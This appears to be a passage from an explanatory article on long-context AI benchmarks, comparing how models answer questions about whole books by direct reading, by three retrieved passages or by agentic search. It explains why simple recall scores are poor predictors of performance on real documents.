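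In the next table, each model is scored only on books that fit in its context window, so the 200K models answered questions about shorter books than the others did.

| Percent correct (window in tokens) | Three passages | Agent with search | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini (1M) | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4.1 (1M) | 50.7 | 58.1 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (1M) | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Claude Opus 4, reasoning (200K) | 49.5 | 64.8 | 74.3 |
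| o1 (200K) | 55.6 | 64.4 | 51.7 |
| Average of 14 model settings | 51.5 | 58.0 | 62.4 |

Reading the whole book worked best on average, and by a wide margin for the strongest models. Google says Gemini 2.5 Flash answers simple needle questions very accurately anywhere in its context window, but the model got only 68 to 73 percent of the questions about books right.

Giving o1 the whole book seems to hurt its accuracy, but much of this has nothing to do with recall. In 31 percent of cases, o1 failed to put its answer in the required format. Of the answers the researchers could read, about 75 percent were correct, more than with search. Claude Sonnet 4 had a similar problem. Evidently, a long text can make a model worse at following instructions as well as at recalling facts.

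*SagaScale* also compares accuracy on books of up to 128,000 tokens with accuracy on all books of up to a million. Accuracy on the full set was 6.3 points lower when models read the whole book, 5.5 points lower with an agent and 6.8 points lower with three passages. The full set includes the short books, so the gap between short and long books must be slightly larger, about 7.4, 6.4 and 8.0 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, as its accuracy stayed level at every length when it read the whole book.

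When the model read only three passages, its input stayed at about 1,500 tokens however long the book was, yet its accuracy still fell on longer books, by as much as when it read the whole book. Input length can't have caused that fall. The right passages may be harder to find in a longer book, or the questions about longer books may be harder for any method. If the questions are harder, part of the fall in whole-book reading isn't a recall problem either.

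### What an agent needs instead

An agent with a search tool needs to write good queries, and it also needs to recognise when it hasn't yet found the answer. Du and colleagues show the importance of this with a simple model. Suppose that after each search the agent gives a right answer with probability a, gives a wrong answer with probability e, and otherwise searches again. With no limit on searches, its accuracy is

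a + (1 − a − e)a + (1 − a − e)²a + … = a / (a + e).

If a is 0.3 and e is 0.1, the agent is right 75 percent of the time. If e is 0.3 because the agent answers too hastily, it is right only 50 percent of the time. Both agents would score 30 percent with a single search, so a test that allows only one search wouldn't reveal the difference.

The results fit this account. Models that gave fewer wrong answers when they chose to answer from three passages tended to do better as agents, with a rank correlation of 0.6. They tended to do worse in the single-search test itself, which doesn't penalize guessing. Ordinary recall scores don't measure this kind of caution, because the answer is nearly always in the text.

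Search also makes the size of the context window matter less. Most of the novels are too long for Claude Opus 4's window. When its reasoning version read the novels directly, it scored 13.9 percent over all 1,124 questions, with questions about novels that didn't fit counted as failures. When it searched the novels as an agent, it scored 64.8 percent. GPT-4.1 mini, whose window could fit every novel, scored 49.6 percent by direct reading.

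These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at both reading and searching. Agents still need some recall, since search results, earlier steps and instructions accumulate in their context. In *SagaScale*, accuracy fell for every model as the number of searches grew, though questions that take more searches are probably also harder.

### Ruling out, comparing and forecasting

Recall scores are most useful for ruling models out, because a high score doesn't guarantee good answers about real documents. In HELMET, seven of the 22 models scored below 55 on the recall set at 128,000 tokens, and none of those seven scored above 39 on document questions. The models with recall scores of at least 85 scored anywhere from 13 to 60 on the same questions.

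A low score is useful for prediction only if it reflects a real failure of recall. In *LEAPS*, Qwen3.5-35B scored zero on MRCR at every length, including 8,000 tokens, but above 93 percent on the recall tasks taken from RULER and HELMET. It probably failed to produce the output in the required format. A low score is also no reason to reject a model that will search the documents instead of reading them whole, as Claude Opus 4 did with the novels.

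A drop in recall score between versions of the same model can be a useful warning. If the questions, the reasoning budget and the treatment of long texts stayed the same, something about the model has changed, and users who depend on long texts have reason to find out what. The drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 was worth investigating, but it didn't show whether the newer model was worse at long programming tasks.

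Predicting performance on real documents is the least supported use of recall scores. The best models score close to the maximum on simple recall, so the scores can no longer rank them, but they differ widely on tasks where facts change or the answer has to be worked out. A user choosing between two such models would learn more from testing them with a few dozen questions about the user's own documents, at their usual length and with the tools the model will have.
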